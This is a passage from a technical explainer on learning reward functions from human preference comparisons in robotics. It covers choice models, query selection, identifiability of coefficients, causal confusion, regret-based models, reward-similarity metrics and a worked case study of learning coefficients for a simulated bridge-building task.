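where C(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Suppose that the mean returns are 12 and 10. If both standard deviations are 1, the model expects the person to choose A 92% of the time. If both are 4, it expects 64%. Bradley–Terry gives 88% in either case. The coefficients or network weights then come from the same cross-entropy loss as before, with this probability in place of the logistic one.

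The formula has no separate term for human error. When the networks agree almost perfectly, the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1, and a careless answer produces a huge loss. Merk and colleagues guard against this with an extra penalty that keeps the average spread near a chosen target. The target therefore also indirectly sets the rate of wrong answers the model allows for. Their formula also assumes that errors at different time steps are independent. This is doubtful, because a network that overrates one moment of a manoeuvre probably overrates the next. With 100 steps and a standard deviation of 0.1 at each, the standard deviation for the whole trajectory is 1 if the errors are independent and 10 if they are perfectly correlated.

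### Choosing which pairs to show

Choosing pairs at random wastes some questions on comparisons that earlier answers have already settled. Much of the work on choosing more informative pairs for linear rewards builds on Sadigh and colleagues, who picked each pair to rule out as many candidate values of the coefficients as possible.

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes the method in full. Doubling w leaves every preference unchanged, so the search can stay among vectors of length 1 or less. The algorithm starts with a probability for each such vector, and every answer lowers the probability of vectors that predicted the opposite. For each candidate pair, the algorithm calculates how much probability each of the two answers would remove on average. It then asks about the pair for which the smaller of these two amounts is largest. In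 practice, the remaining vectors split about evenly on that pair.

Finding each question takes time and keeps the person waiting, so Bıyık and Sadigh choose ten at once. Because the ten best-scoring pairs might be nearly identical, one of their methods starts with the best 200 and repeatedly drops the lower-scoring of the two most similar pairs until ten remain.

Bıyık and colleagues later found that the rule is flawed because it gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories. For such a pair, every vector gives each answer a probability of ½, so either answer appears to remove half the probability, although it reveals nothing. The method had worked only because the search tends to settle on other pairs that score well. The method can still pick questions that are very hard to answer. If a robot is learning how fast to move and the only information so far is that the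 right speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, the rule can lead it to ask whether 4.9 is better than 5.1.

Their replacement is expected information, which for a pair is

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if w were known)

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. If the two trajectories are identical, both answers are equally likely whether or not w is known, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If half the remaining vectors clearly favour A and half clearly favour B, the answer is just as hard to predict, but a person who knows what they want can give it easily. The score is then 1 − 0 = 1 bit, whereas the old rule scores both questions the same.

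Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into baskets, and with 12 people on a robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. They rated the expected-information questions easier on all three tasks, and on the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour learned from them. Researchers can also use expected information to decide when to stop asking. They assign each question a penalty and stop when every question's expected information is less than its penalty.

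A neural network has too many weights to track a probability for every setting, so researchers use an ensemble of networks instead. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most. This avoids the problem with identical trajectories, because every network predicts 50% for them and the variance is zero. But they describe the method as a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. To avoid relying on a single method, Merk and colleagues choose a third of their pairs at random, a third because the networks disagree on them, and a third by matching a trajectory from after the latest refit with an older one. They also give the agent a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, which makes it more likely to produce informative trajectories.

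For error-free answers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measure disagreement exactly by computing the smallest and largest values of w·d that the constraints so far allow for a candidate pair. If both values have the same sign, the answer is already known. Otherwise, a wider range makes the question more useful. In the two worked comparisons, let ε be close to zero and B = 1. For a 4-step success against a 9-step failure, w·d is positive for every permitted w, so the question is unnecessary. For a 20-step success against a 3-step failure, w·d ranges from −5 to 1, so the question is worth asking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply this method to made-up feature totals instead of recorded trajectories, and only consider pairs that differ in at most two features, which they expect to be easier to judge.

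A recent version, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), also uses demonstrations that people have already given the robot. People giving demonstrations tend to attend to some features and neglect others. For example, someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee mug may keep it well clear of a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. An earlier method sorts the features into those that the demonstrations cover well, those that they leave underspecified and those that don't matter. Merker and colleagues keep what the demonstrations imply about the well-covered features, discard what they imply about the underspecified ones, and assume that the coefficients of the irrelevant ones are near zero. The pairs with the highest expected information then tend to differ in the underspecified features, because most of the uncertainty is about those.

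In simulations of two robot-arm tasks, with five runs per set-up, the behaviour that the learned reward ranked highest scored better on the true reward with the new starting point than with the standard one, by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The robot can also tell people which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, both the new starting point and the explanations improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. However, the researchers gave the system the correct list of underspecified features and told participants the robot's objectives. Errors in the list would carry over into the questions.

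Explanations also led the simulated people who followed them to look only at the underspecified features, so their answers gave no information about how to trade those features off against the rest. When only one feature was underspecified, the learned reward improved quickly over the first few questions and then got worse.

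## Which coefficients can comparisons determine?

In a linear reward, the coefficients w affect the predicted answers only through w·d, where d is the difference in feature totals between two trajectories. If a change to w leaves w·d the same for every pair that people compared, the data fit the old and new coefficients equally well. Some of these changes are harmless because the best policy stays the same, but others change the best policy, for example from delivering parcels to never delivering them.

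### Overall scale

Doubling every coefficient doubles every return and leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. If people always chose the trajectory with the higher return, their answers would fit the original and doubled coefficients equally well. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people make mistakes determines the scale. Suppose trajectory A returns 1 more than trajectory B. The model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time with the original coefficients and 88% with the doubled ones. If 73 people in 100 choose A, the original scale fits better. However, the answers determine only the product of the reward scale and people's reliability, because a careful person with small rewards answers just like a careless person with large ones.

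Multiplying a learned reward by any positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The scale matters when engineers add the learned reward to another reward. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated off-road robot on the sum of a task reward and a learned reward. They normalised both, then multiplied the learned reward by 0.1 or 0.2.

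People's mistakes in comparisons also carry information about the relative size of different rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that can play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble, with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some positive amount. Gambling is the better policy if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, someone who compares the outcomes without error ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so their answers don't show whether the agent should gamble.

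In theory, Bradley–Terry errors solve this, because their frequency depends on the difference in reward. With a win worth 11, people would wrongly choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 answers, and with a win worth 9, about once in 8,100. Nobody collects enough answers to see that difference. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, people would choose the win 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, and a few thousand answers could be enough to detect the difference. It would be simpler to ask people whether they prefer the gamble to the safe option.

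### The same amount for every step

The warehouse robot gets 20 for a delivery and −1 for each step, with γ = 0.99. Delivering by the 10-step dry route returns 8.7, and wandering forever returns −100. If the reward for every step is raised by 2, from −1 to 1, delivering returns 27.8 and wandering returns 100, so the best policy is never to deliver.

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal this change. For two five-step clips, it adds 10 to each return (ignoring discounting), so the difference between them stays the same. The entry for steps in d is zero for every pair, so the fit never updates the coefficient on steps. Knox and colleagues prove that answers based on summed reward have this limitation whenever episodes can end at different times, and they encountered it in their own experiments. They suggest it may partly explain why researchers so often make every episode the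 same length.

One way to determine a constant added to each step's reward is to let clips run past the end of an episode and fix the reward at zero for every step after it. Suppose the robot makes its delivery, ending the episode, on the third step of a five-step clip. Adding 2 per step raises that clip's return by 6, but it raises the return of a clip in which the robot wanders for all five steps by 10. The difference between the returns changes by 4, so people's comparisons can show whether the 2 belongs in the reward. If a task never ends, a constant c does no harm, because it raises every policy's return by the same c/(1 − γ).

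Adding a constant to the reward for every step is different from adding a constant to every coefficient. Suppose a success is worth 10 and each step −1. Succeeding in 8 steps returns 2, and failing in 1 step returns −1. Subtracting 1 from both coefficients changes the success's return to 9 − 16 = −7 and the failure's to −2, so the failure now ranks higher. Subtracting k from every coefficient lowers each trajectory's return by k times the sum of its feature totals, which usually differs between trajectories.

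Adding the same constant to every coefficient doesn't change how trajectories compare when exactly one feature applies at each step and all trajectories have the same length. The Hungry-Thirsty task has one coefficient for each of its four possible states, and each episode lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 1 from all four coefficients lowers every return by 200. In most other tasks, someone comparing learned coefficients with hand-tuned ones may multiply a whole set by a positive number but may not add a constant to it.

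### Segments and whole trajectories

Because potential-based bonuses add up to the same total over every complete trajectory from a given start, comparisons between complete trajectories can't detect them.

Segments are different because they can stop anywhere. For example, a shaping bonus might use a potential of −3 times the robot's distance from the bay. Suppose two four-step segments start in the same state, but the robot ends 4 cells closer to the bay in the first and back where it began in the second. Without discounting, the bonus adds 12 to the first segment's total reward and nothing to the second's, so the predicted preference between them changes.

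Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly or within bounds what unlimited comparisons leave undetermined:

| What people compare | Errors | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Bradley–Terry | Nothing |
| Complete trajectories | Bradley–Terry | Potential-based terms |
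| Segments of any length | None | Scale, and in some environments more |
| Complete trajectories | None | At least scale and potential-based terms |
| Gambles between complete trajectories | None | Scale and potential-based terms |

In every row, comparisons also cannot determine the rewards for moves that never occur in the trajectories people could see. The potential in these results must have the same value at every starting state, because otherwise comparing trajectories with different starts would reveal the difference.

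The result in the first row depends on comparing segments of different lengths, including an empty one. An empty segment has a return of 0, so if people prefer a single step to an empty segment 73% of the time, the reward for that step is 1. In real studies, people compare clips of equal length, so their choices can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step. The theorems also assume that people judge segments by their return and that the discount factor is known. Knox and colleagues point out that if each segment is a single step, as in much work on fine-tuning language models, the answers carry no information about the discount factor.

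Fitting a reward to complete trajectories is therefore safe if the aim is to find the best policy in the same environment and the errors in the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. But nothing in the fitting process makes the reward include a bonus that would help an agent learn.

### Features that rise and fall together

The pairs of trajectories that people compare can leave more about the coefficients undetermined than the theorems suggest. Suppose the robot uses exactly 2 units of energy per step in every trajectory. A trajectory that is n steps longer than another then uses 2n more units of energy, so only the sum w_steps + 2w_energy affects the answers. If that sum is −3, the coefficients (w_steps, w_energy) = (−3, 0) and (−1, −1) fit the answers equally well.

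With a two-speed motor, the robot can take a slow route that uses 10 steps and 10 units of energy, or a fast one that uses 6 steps and 18 units. If the coefficients are −3 per step and 0 per unit of energy, the slow route returns −30 and the fast one −18, so the robot takes the fast one. If both coefficients are −1, the routes return −20 and −24, so it takes the slow one. Penalising large coefficients selects (−0.6, −1.2), but only because that is the shortest vector that fits the comparisons. To determine the coefficients from preferences, engineers need comparisons in which steps and energy vary independently.

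The same problem occurs with neural networks, which can confuse many more features. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated tasks: moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They generated trajectories by adding random actions to a trained expert's behaviour, used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each of 52,326 pairs per task, and fitted a network to the labels. Then they trained new agents on the learned reward and on the true one, with three runs each.

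| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the patient's head, so the robot moved the spoon there. In the reaching data, faster joint movement correlated slightly with higher reward, so the arm folded up and spun at speeds absent from the training data.

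For the reaching task, performance rose almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features that Tien and colleagues removed. Removal didn't help with feeding, because the true reward depends on the misleading feature. Leaving out a relevant feature was worse. When the reward model had no information about the food, agents trained on it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% when it did. An agent that couldn't observe the food but trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so the failures came from the information missing from the reward model.

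Scratching depends on a combination of contact, movement and force that the network failed to learn from the raw measurements. Performance rose sharply once the researchers supplied a ready-made feature for "scratched". This result supports using hand-chosen features, even when people's answers set the coefficients.

The study's setup is harder than the usual training loop because the researchers collected all the comparisons before training the agent. In a loop like Christiano and colleagues', people would soon see clips of the spinning arm and could mark them as bad. Even so, high accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on. With noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse agents than models with 98.5%.

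### Asking people for their reasons

A comparison alone doesn't show which differences between two trajectories the person cared about, but the person can often explain. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is always red, a reward for redness fits the person's answers as well as a reward for size does. The person can resolve the ambiguity by adding "because the box is larger."

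One method uses the reason a person gives for choosing one trajectory over another. It turns each trajectory into a vector and uses a language model to turn the reason into another. It then splits each trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason's vector and a remainder, both of which contribute to the reward. Training makes the part along the reason explain the person's choice. The strict version also pushes the two trajectories' remainders to contribute equally, while a looser version only encourages the part along the reason to outweigh the rest.

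For a linear reward, the same idea would show which coefficient to change in one of the earlier worked comparisons. There, the preferred trajectory succeeded but took two more steps than its rival. If the person says "because it succeeded", only the success coefficient should rise. The strict version would also pull the coefficient on steps towards zero, which is wrong if the person dislikes extra steps too. Hwang and colleagues recommend the looser version when people's reasons vary.

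They tested the method on simulated tasks with a large and a small cube, using 1,000 synthetic comparisons per task and three runs, and then swapped the colours. On picking up the larger cube, a standard reward model chose correctly 54% of the time. Training it jointly on a second task in which the larger cube was blue raised this to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. When the reward model worked from camera images, the figures were 17%, 17% and 71%. Since 17% is far below chance, the standard model was relying on colour. Without images, reasons for only a quarter of the pairs were enough to reach 78%.

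More varied comparisons can partly replace reasons. With four tasks, two with a red target and two with a blue one, the model without reasons averaged 86% after the colour swap, against 88% for the strict method. With images, though, reasons raised the average from about 71% to 99%.

The reasons in these experiments were synthetic and always correct. Nayak and colleagues used reasons from people, who compared 350 pairs of robot journeys and ticked tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward network had to predict the tags as well as the choices. Three people who didn't know which policy was which then compared the trained robots' journeys. With the learned reward weighted at 0.2, they favoured robots trained from choices alone in 23% of comparisons, and robots trained with the tags in 67%. Replacing the tags with a simple penalty on large or jumpy rewards gave 82%, and using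 both gave 80%. The tags did better than choices alone, but this small experiment doesn't show that they add much to ordinary regularisation.

### Do people add up rewards?

So far, people have judged a clip by its summed reward. Suppose each step costs 1, and a vehicle takes two steps towards its goal in one clip and two steps away from it in another. Both clips sum to −2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts a coin toss, though almost everyone would choose the first. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When every action has a predictable result,

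regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

where V* is the highest return the agent could still get from a state. If the goal is n steps away, V* = −n. The clip that moves towards the goal has a regret of −n − (−2 − (n − 2)) = 0, and the clip that moves away has a regret of −n − (−2 − (n + 2)) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic function gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip. When chance is involved, regret measures the quality of the decision and ignores luck, so buying a winning lottery ticket still counts as a mistake.

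To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery game on a 10×10 grid and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. On held-out answers, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the typical probability assigned to a person's actual answer was 54% with summed reward and 57% with regret. Regret describes people's answers better, but neither predicts individual answers well.

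The researchers then fitted rewards to the human answers. With about 180 comparisons or more, both assumptions led to near-optimal behaviour. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret assumption did so more often. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than a random policy when those pairs were left out. However, calculating regret takes a lot of computation because it requires the best policy for each candidate reward. The regret assumption also requires people to be able to recognise a good decision.

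*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds the value that a person assigns to a clip's last state to the clip's summed reward, which separates what the person wants from what they expect to happen next. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between summed reward and regret, and notes that most work still assumes summed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates comparisons between whole trajectories instead of clips, although this makes it harder to work out which actions led to the preference.

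No model of people will be exactly right, as Skalse and Abate (2024) argue about demonstrations in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, so it matters how a wrong model affects the learned reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the engineer fits a reward function as if they judged by summed reward. The fitted function then approximates the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each step's regret.

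In the warehouse, with a reward of 20 for a delivery, −1 per step and no discounting, a step towards the bay has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2. The fitted reward is 0 for each step closer, including the one that delivers the parcel, and −2 for each step away. The 20 no longer appears, but the best policy is still to drive straight to the bay. The fitted reward equals the original reward plus a potential-based bonus with V* as the potential, which is close to what Ng and colleagues recommended. In tests on 100 small tasks, agents learned faster from a fitted reward of this kind than from the true reward.

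Comparisons between short clips can therefore supply shaping that comparisons between finished deliveries can't. But the resulting coefficients reflect which decisions are good in one particular warehouse rather than what people value, so they may no longer fit if the dynamics change.

The hidden constant can also undo the benefit. Suppose the fit adds 1.5 to every step, which equal-length clips can't rule out. A step closer then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so each round trip earns 1 and the robot shuttles back and forth without ever delivering. Knox and colleagues compared agents trained on the fitted function with agents that took the action it scored highest in each state. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the highest-reward loop's total reward predicted which agent did better. Including zero-reward steps after the end of an episode moved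 the constant closer to its proper value.

Researchers can also try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some participants each clip's summed reward or regret, and trained others to calculate one of the two. Both approaches brought answers closer to the intended rule. But when people learned a rule in one game and then judged clips from another, only the training in summed reward carried over. Participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating. Bringing answers closer to the rule didn't guarantee a better reward function, since the rewards fitted after training in summed reward performed comparatively poorly. Rewording the question takes less effort, but it had a significant effect only for some rules and settings.

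### Measuring how close a learned reward is

**Cosine similarity** compares the direction of two coefficient vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that differ only in scale, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If the true coefficients on delivery and steps are (20, −1) and the learned ones are (20, 1), the similarity is 0.995, even though the learned reward encourages the robot to wander forever. The similarity also depends on the units. If the engineer counts steps in tens, the same two rewards become (20, −10) and (20, 10), and the similarity falls to 0.6. Low similarity can also be harmless. The vectors (−3, 0) and (−0.6, −1.2) from the energy example have a similarity of 0.45 but rank every trajectory in the data identically.

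**The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient** compares rankings instead of coefficients. Muslimani and colleagues define it as

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite ways, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. Take four trajectories in the warehouse:

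| Trajectory | Person's rank | Return, wet cell = −1 | Return, wet cell = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers in 10 dry steps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Delivers in 6 steps, 2 of them wet | 2 (tie) | 12 | 8 |
| Delivers in 12 dry steps | 2 (tie) | 8 | 8 |
| Gives up after 10 dry steps | 4 | −10 | −10 |

With a coefficient of −1 on wet cells, the reward function ranks four of the six pairs as the person does, reverses one, and ranks one that the person considers tied, so TAC = 3/√(5 × 6) = 0.55. With −3, it matches the person on all six pairs, including the tie, so TAC = 1.

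TAC can be calculated from a person's judgements without knowing the true reward. Rescaling the reward doesn't change TAC, and neither does adding potential-based terms if the trajectories share the same distribution of starting states. But TAC counts every misordered pair equally, whether one trajectory was disastrous or the two were almost equally good, and it covers only the trajectories in the list. Without ties, TAC is twice the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, minus 1, so the reward that made the arm spin would have scored about 0.93 on its test pairs.

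Rankings of single trajectories also provide little information about risk. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, arriving returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and crashing returns −50. A car that arrives 90% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 4, which beats staying parked. If crashing returned −100, the same car would average −1 and do worse than staying parked, although the order of the three outcomes would not change. TAC can detect this difference if people also rank such mixtures of outcomes.

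**The EPIC distance**, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares the rewards for individual moves. It first removes potential-based terms by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + average of [γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

where the average runs over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Next, it takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

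EPIC needs a true reward for comparison, and its result depends on which moves are sampled. When Tien and colleagues sampled moves from the data used to fit the reward, models learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than models learned from perfect ones. The order reversed when they sampled moves that agents made during training. EPIC also ignores a constant added to every move, so it can give a distance of 0 between a reward that makes the robot deliver and one that makes it wander, unless the sample includes the zero-reward steps after an episode ends.

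The most direct test of a learned reward is retraining, which means training a new agent on it and scoring the agent's behaviour with the true reward or human judgements. This immediately reveals the spinning arm. But retraining is slow, and the score also depends on the algorithm, its settings and luck. If a correct reward is sparse, the agent may never find the goal, and the reward will fail the test. A faulty reward can also pass because the agent never discovers how to exploit it.

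Tien and colleagues used a check that helps to tell whether an agent fails because of its learned reward or because of its training. They used the learned reward to score both the agent trained on it and a good agent trained on the true reward. On the reaching task, the agent trained on the learned reward spun its arm and scored 45.0, while the good agent scored 3.4, so the learned reward was at fault. If the good agent had scored higher, the training would have been at fault.

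## How close did learned coefficients come in a bridge-building task?

El Amrani's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for the Construction of Spanning Structures* describes a student project at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, from the 2023–24 academic year. El Amrani set out to replace a hand-tuned linear reward with a learned one. He kept the six features that colleagues at the university had chosen and learned only the coefficients, so the two rewards can be compared coefficient by coefficient.

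### The bridge and its hand-tuned reward

The hand-tuned reward comes from *Reinforcement learning for scaffold-free construction of spanning structures* by Vallat, Wang and colleagues (2023), who wanted robots to build arches without scaffolding. An arch can't stand until its last block is in place, so one robot arm holds the unfinished end while another adds the next block. In their simplified simulation, the arms place hexagonal blocks between two supports on a flat grid of triangles. After each placement, the simulator checks whether friction, compression and the arm still holding a block can keep the structure up.

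In El Amrani's version, a single agent controls both arms and places each new block against the last one. The supports are 1 to 7 triangles apart. An episode ends when the bridge stands without help, when it collapses, or when a new block overlaps an old one. The agent can place at most 15 blocks.

Vallat (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Assembly of a Spanning Structure*, tried several sets of coefficients and kept the best:

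| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Success: the bridge connects the supports and stands by itself | 5 |
| Failure: a collapse or an overlap | −2 |
| Closer: the new block narrows the gap | 0.4 |
| Sides: each contact the new block makes | 0.05 |
| Opposing sides: each opposing side the new block creates | 0 |
| Action: each block placed | −0.2 |

The Success and Failure terms describe the goal. According to Vallat, they would be enough in principle, but such a sparse reward generally works worse than one with added terms that guide the agent. A penalty for each block speeds up learning, though it sometimes leads the agent to fail early instead of trying. The Closer reward is the same however much a block narrows the gap, so the agent gets more reward by approaching in many small steps. This favours an arch rather than a straight row of blocks, which can only span gaps of up to 4.

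Vallat included the Opposing sides feature because a block wedged between two opposite faces would have to fit exactly, and sliding it in could upset the whole structure. The simulator does not model this problem. Vallat argued for a penalty, but the feature's coefficient was 0 in the best set.

### Twenty rounds of questions

El Amrani adapted the training loop of Christiano and colleagues but asked for comparisons of complete building attempts, which last only a few seconds, instead of clips. The agent trained for 1,000 episodes in each of the loop's 20 rounds, and El Amrani fitted the coefficients with the Bradley–Terry model. A new agent then trained for 20,000 episodes on the finished reward.

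The full budget was 400 comparisons, or 20 per round on average. El Amrani allocated them using a "hyperbolic" schedule. In imitation, an open-source library that inspired the project's code, this means fewer comparisons in later rounds. The fit used only the latest 100 comparisons, so early ones eventually dropped out.

El Amrani learned a linear reward in three ways:

- from synthetic comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, with Vallat's reward giving the answers
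- from synthetic comparisons of the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most, after drawing twice as many pairs as needed
- from a person's comparisons of randomly chosen pairs

Technical problems stopped the run with a person after 11 of the 20 rounds. If it followed the same schedule as the others, the person had been asked more than 220 questions by then. In a fourth run, El Amrani replaced the linear reward with a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images and grids, and trained it on synthetic comparisons.

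### The coefficients side by side

While fitting a linear reward, El Amrani repeatedly rescaled the coefficients and shifted them so that their average was zero. For comparison, the project's tables give Vallat's coefficients in shifted form too, with their average of 0.54 subtracted from each:

| Feature | Vallat's original | Vallat's, shifted | Initial guess | Synthetic, random pairs | Synthetic, disagreement | Person, 11 rounds |
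|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 4.46 | 0.51 | 3.44 | 2.28 | 3.07 |
| Failure | −2 | −2.54 | −1.37 | −2.80 | −2.22 | −3.78 |
| Closer | 0.4 | −0.14 | 3.46 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Action | −0.2 | −0.74 | −2.80 | −0.84 | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Sides | 0.05 | −0.49 | 1.22 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −1.25 |
| Opposing sides | 0 | −0.54 | −1.01 | −0.36 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Cosine similarity to the shifted column | | 1 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

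The initial guess is the random starting point of the run with synthetic comparisons and random pairs. El Amrani doesn't report cosine similarities, so those in the last row are calculated here from the published coefficients.

Twenty rounds raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.97, but the score depends almost entirely on Success and Failure, because their coefficients are much larger than the others. Replacing the four smaller numbers in the shifted column with zeros still gives a similarity of 0.98 to the full column, higher than any of the learned rewards. A score of 0.97 therefore mostly shows that the fit gave Success and Failure the right signs and roughly the right proportion. It is little evidence of how well the fit recovered the helpers, which were the part that needed tuning.

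El Amrani notes that choosing pairs by disagreement led to a substantially lower coefficient on Success than choosing them at random (2.28 against 3.44). Most of this difference is due to overall scale, because all the large coefficients in the disagreement run are smaller. Rescaling that run's coefficient vector to the same length as the one from random pairs raises the 2.28 to 3.22.

### Shifting the coefficients changes the reward

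El Amrani cites Christiano and colleagues for the zero-mean step, but they shifted their network's rewards, which doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length. El Amrani shifted the coefficients instead, which can change how attempts of different lengths compare. The documentation for the imitation library warns that episodes of varying length can seriously confound an evaluation.

Suppose the agent can either finish a seven-block bridge or fail on its first block. Each block of the bridge narrows the gap and touches one neighbour, except the last, which touches two. With Vallat's original coefficients and the project's discount factor of 0.9, finishing returns about 4.0 and failing returns about −2.2. With the shifted coefficients, finishing returns about −5 and failing about −3.8, so the agent does better by failing. The cosine similarity between the original and shifted coefficients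 is 0.97, the same score as the best learned reward.

The benchmark agent, which El Amrani trained directly on Vallat's reward, probably used the original coefficients. Its average return was 6.03, but no episode could return more than 4.46 with the shifted coefficients, because all of them except Success are negative. The learned rewards had to satisfy the zero-mean rule throughout, and the shifted column isn't necessarily the right target for them.

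Vallat's coefficients can be given a mean of zero without changing what they reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to Success, 0.9 to Failure and 0.1 to Action raises the discounted return of every episode that ends in success or failure by exactly 1. A one-block episode gains 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. A three-block episode gains 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271 for its blocks and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for its ending, which also total 1. This is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every unfinished state. Only an attempt that runs out of blocks would gain a different amount.

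Subtracting 1.71 times this pattern from Vallat's original coefficients gives a mean of zero:

| Feature | Equivalent zero-mean coefficient |
|---|---|
| Success | 3.46 |
| Failure | −3.54 |
| Closer | 0.40 |
| Action | −0.37 |
| Sides | 0.05 |
| Opposing sides | 0 |

Measured against these numbers, the initial guess scores 0.37, the reward from random pairs 0.98, the reward from disagreement 0.99 and the person's reward 0.94. All four are closer than they were to the earlier reference, and disagreement now ranks above random choice. El Amrani had concluded that disagreement brought little benefit for the extra time it took (3 days and 13 hours, compared with 2 days and 13 hours). Changing the reference reversed the order of the two methods, but with one run of each, neither order is strong evidence that one method is better.

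### Why three coefficients went wrong

In the run with random pairs, Closer is the only coefficient whose sign differs from the shifted hand-tuned one. El Amrani attributes this error to its high starting value of 3.46. But Vallat's original coefficient was positive and became negative (−0.14) only through the shift, so all three learned rewards have the right sign.

The learned rewards overvalue Closer. The difference between success and failure is worth 17.5 Closer bonuses in Vallat's reward, but only 8.4, 8.8 and 9.0 in the three learned rewards. A bad starting point could explain one such error, but three similar ones suggest a common cause.

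Discounting may explain the higher Closer coefficient learned from the synthetic comparisons. In El Amrani's equations, the synthetic answers depend on undiscounted returns, but the fitted model discounts them. Vallat's coefficients give a seven-block bridge an undiscounted return of 6.80 and a four-block bridge 6.05. Discounting reverses the order, with returns of 3.99 and 4.54. To match the synthetic answers, the fit therefore has to reward extra blocks more, and raising Closer is one way to do that. Discounting wouldn't explain the person's answers, but someone watching a bridge grow may like to see the gap shrink.

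El Amrani's training curves suggest that the high coefficient helped during roughly the first 1,000 episodes and hurt later. The project illustrates this with a finished bridge that has a useless block on top, and its explanation is that the agent probably placed the block because it narrowed the gap. The coefficients don't really support that explanation. One extra gap-narrowing block just before the bridge closes lowers the discounted return by 0.28 under Vallat's reward and by 0.58 under the reward learned from random pairs, so the learned reward discourages the block more. The agent may have placed it by chance, since it chose actions partly at random during training.

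A high Closer coefficient could do more damage at the start of a bridge. In a slightly different version of the task, Vallat found that agents facing a gap of 3 often put a block on the edge of each support, which earned the largest immediate reward but made the bridge impossible to finish. A higher Closer coefficient makes it harder for an agent to learn to stop doing this.

The Action and Opposing sides coefficients went wrong mainly in the person's run, where they ended at 0.41 and 0.78. In the early rounds most attempts failed on the first or second block, and the person tended to choose the more elaborate structure, even if several of its blocks were in nonsensical places. Elaborate structures contain more blocks and more opposing sides, so the fitted reward function credited both. Both coefficients were falling when the run stopped, and El Amrani reasonably suspects that more rounds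 would have brought them closer to Vallat's.

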